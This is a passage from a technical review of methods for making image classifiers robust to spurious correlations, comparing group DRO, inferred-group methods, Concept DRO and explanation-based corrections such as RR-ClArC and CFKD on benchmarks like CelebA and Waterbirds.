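To test the new method, Jo and colleagues altered CelebA so that all the blond men in the training set were without glasses and all those in the test set wore them. In the training set, glasses therefore became a sign that a man was not blond, although the group labels recorded only hair color and gender. Worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% on the original data to 59.8% for group DRO, and from 90.4% to 72.1% for the new method.

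This is one of the few tests in which the score depends on an attribute missing from the group labels. The method recovered part of the loss without information about glasses, but it still scored 18 points lower than on the original data. It also needs a group label for every training image, so it doesn't reduce the labeling work.

Their Waterbirds experiments also confirm that the dataset labels three species of landbird as waterbirds. Correcting these labels raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 90.6% to 94.1%. On the uncorrected data, the new method beat group DRO by only 0.2 points, so the label errors affected the score far more than the choice between the two methods did.

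### Why data alone cannot identify the spurious feature

Whether a correlation is spurious depends on the task, and the training data may be consistent with more than one task. Suppose each photograph shows an animal in a habitat. The animal and the habitat each match the recorded class 95% of the time, and they vary independently within each class.

Whether the animal or the habitat in an image is spurious depends on which of them the model is meant to recognise. The images and labels are identical for both tasks, so a method that receives nothing else must produce the same model for both.

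Now suppose the spurious feature is random in the test data, while the intended one still indicates the right class 95% of the time. A model that classifies by the animal scores 95% if the task is to identify animals and 50% if it is to identify habitats. A model that chooses at random whenever the animal and habitat disagree scores 72.5% on both tasks. No method can guarantee a higher score than that on both, and collecting more data of the same kind would not help.

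Methods that infer groups avoid this problem by adding an assumption, usually that the spurious feature is easier to learn than the intended one. When the intended feature is easier, a first model's mistakes are examples that conflict with it, and giving them more weight would push the second model towards the spurious feature.

A person can instead supply the missing information. *Label Efficient Group Robustness via Out of Distribution Concept Curation* (2024) argues that in some situations the spurious attribute has to be defined with external information. Its method, Concept DRO, starts with a collection of images, from any source, that represent a concept such as gender. It estimates each training image's group from its similarity to the collection and applies a robust training objective to the estimated groups.

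On three image datasets, Concept DRO beat methods that don't use attribute labels by up to 33.1% and was competitive with the best methods that do. Collecting images of a concept takes much less work than labelling a whole training set, but someone first has to suspect that the concept matters.

### Corrections that use explanations

The 2026 reproducibility study tested corrections based on explanations of a model's predictions. It compared them with group DRO and last-layer retraining on nine datasets or dataset versions, including tissue images from two hospitals and photographs of ovarian follicles. Except for the follicles, each had only 1,000 images for training and validation, and the rarest groups had eight training and two validation images. All the corrections started from the same ResNet-18 classifiers.

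- P-ClArC uses labels for the spurious feature to find a direction in the network's internal values that represents it, then removes that component.
- RR-ClArC finds a direction in the same way, then retrains the network with a penalty for reacting to it.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) changes each image slightly until the classifier gives a different answer. A teacher, in practice a human expert, then judges whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, the method adds the altered image to the training data with its original class.

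The next table averages the published results over the nine datasets.

| Method | Average of the group accuracies | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% |

Group DRO had higher worst-group accuracy than last-layer retraining on seven of the nine datasets, but higher average group accuracy on only five. The comparison put last-layer retraining at a disadvantage because on most datasets it used only 32 images. The network had already seen these images in training and usually classified them perfectly, so there was little loss left to reduce. This probably explains why last-layer retraining did so much worse than in Joshi and colleagues' experiments.

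RR-ClArC and CFKD gained more than group DRO on average, but they need different kinds of human input. RR-ClArC requires labels for the spurious feature, just as group DRO does. With groups found by SpRAy instead of the true ones, RR-ClArC's average group accuracy fell by 3.4 points over the five datasets with usable labels. Group DRO's fell by only 0.8 points, but its worst-group accuracy on one version of the hospital images dropped from 75.6% to 38.6%, which is lower than the model's 42.1% before correction.

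CFKD needs no list of spurious features. If a classifier's answer changes from "not smiling" to "smiling" because a watermark has become bolder, the teacher only has to notice that the person is still not smiling. The same check would expose a feature that nobody had thought of, so CFKD is the most promising of these corrections for unlabelled features.

The experiments don't test that possibility well. Each dataset was meant to have only one spurious feature, and the scores measure only that one. The teacher was a second model trained on data with equal groups. Such data would not exist if nobody knew the groups. A human teacher would have had to judge about 4,000 altered images per dataset. On the same version of the hospital images, CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy to 36.2%, and the researchers could not tell from the altered images what had gone wrong.

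### When an inferred group fits better than a human label

One advantage of inferred groups is that they can reflect a model's actual errors. For instance, if a model wrongly treats "not" as a sign of contradiction, its mistakes will include MultiNLI hypotheses that contain "not" but that the human labels count as having no negation. JTT would give these examples more weight.

Some results support this defence. In Joshi and colleagues' comparison on Waterbirds, Spare had higher worst-group accuracy than any method with full labels, although it beat PDE by just 1.3 points. On UrbanCars, EIIL matched group DRO, which had training labels for all eight groups. Learning from Failure did much better than group DRO on Biased MNIST, where the human labels covered one of seven features.

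Spare and EIIL had validation labels for the features on which Joshi and colleagues scored them. Zhou and colleagues' group-conditional DRO, which finds hard examples within flawed groups, had similar validation labels. A stronger test would be to tune a method with labels for one feature and score it on another. The closest evidence comes from UrbanCars, where Li and colleagues found a trade-off between two features for JTT and EIIL.

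The reproducibility study found two unlabelled features by accident. In the hospital images, SpRAy grouped pictures with a black bar across them, which occurred in only one class. In CelebA, it grouped faces by background colour instead of by gender. These may be the kind of features that human labels leave out, but the researchers did not try to correct them, partly because they had no labels to measure the result with.
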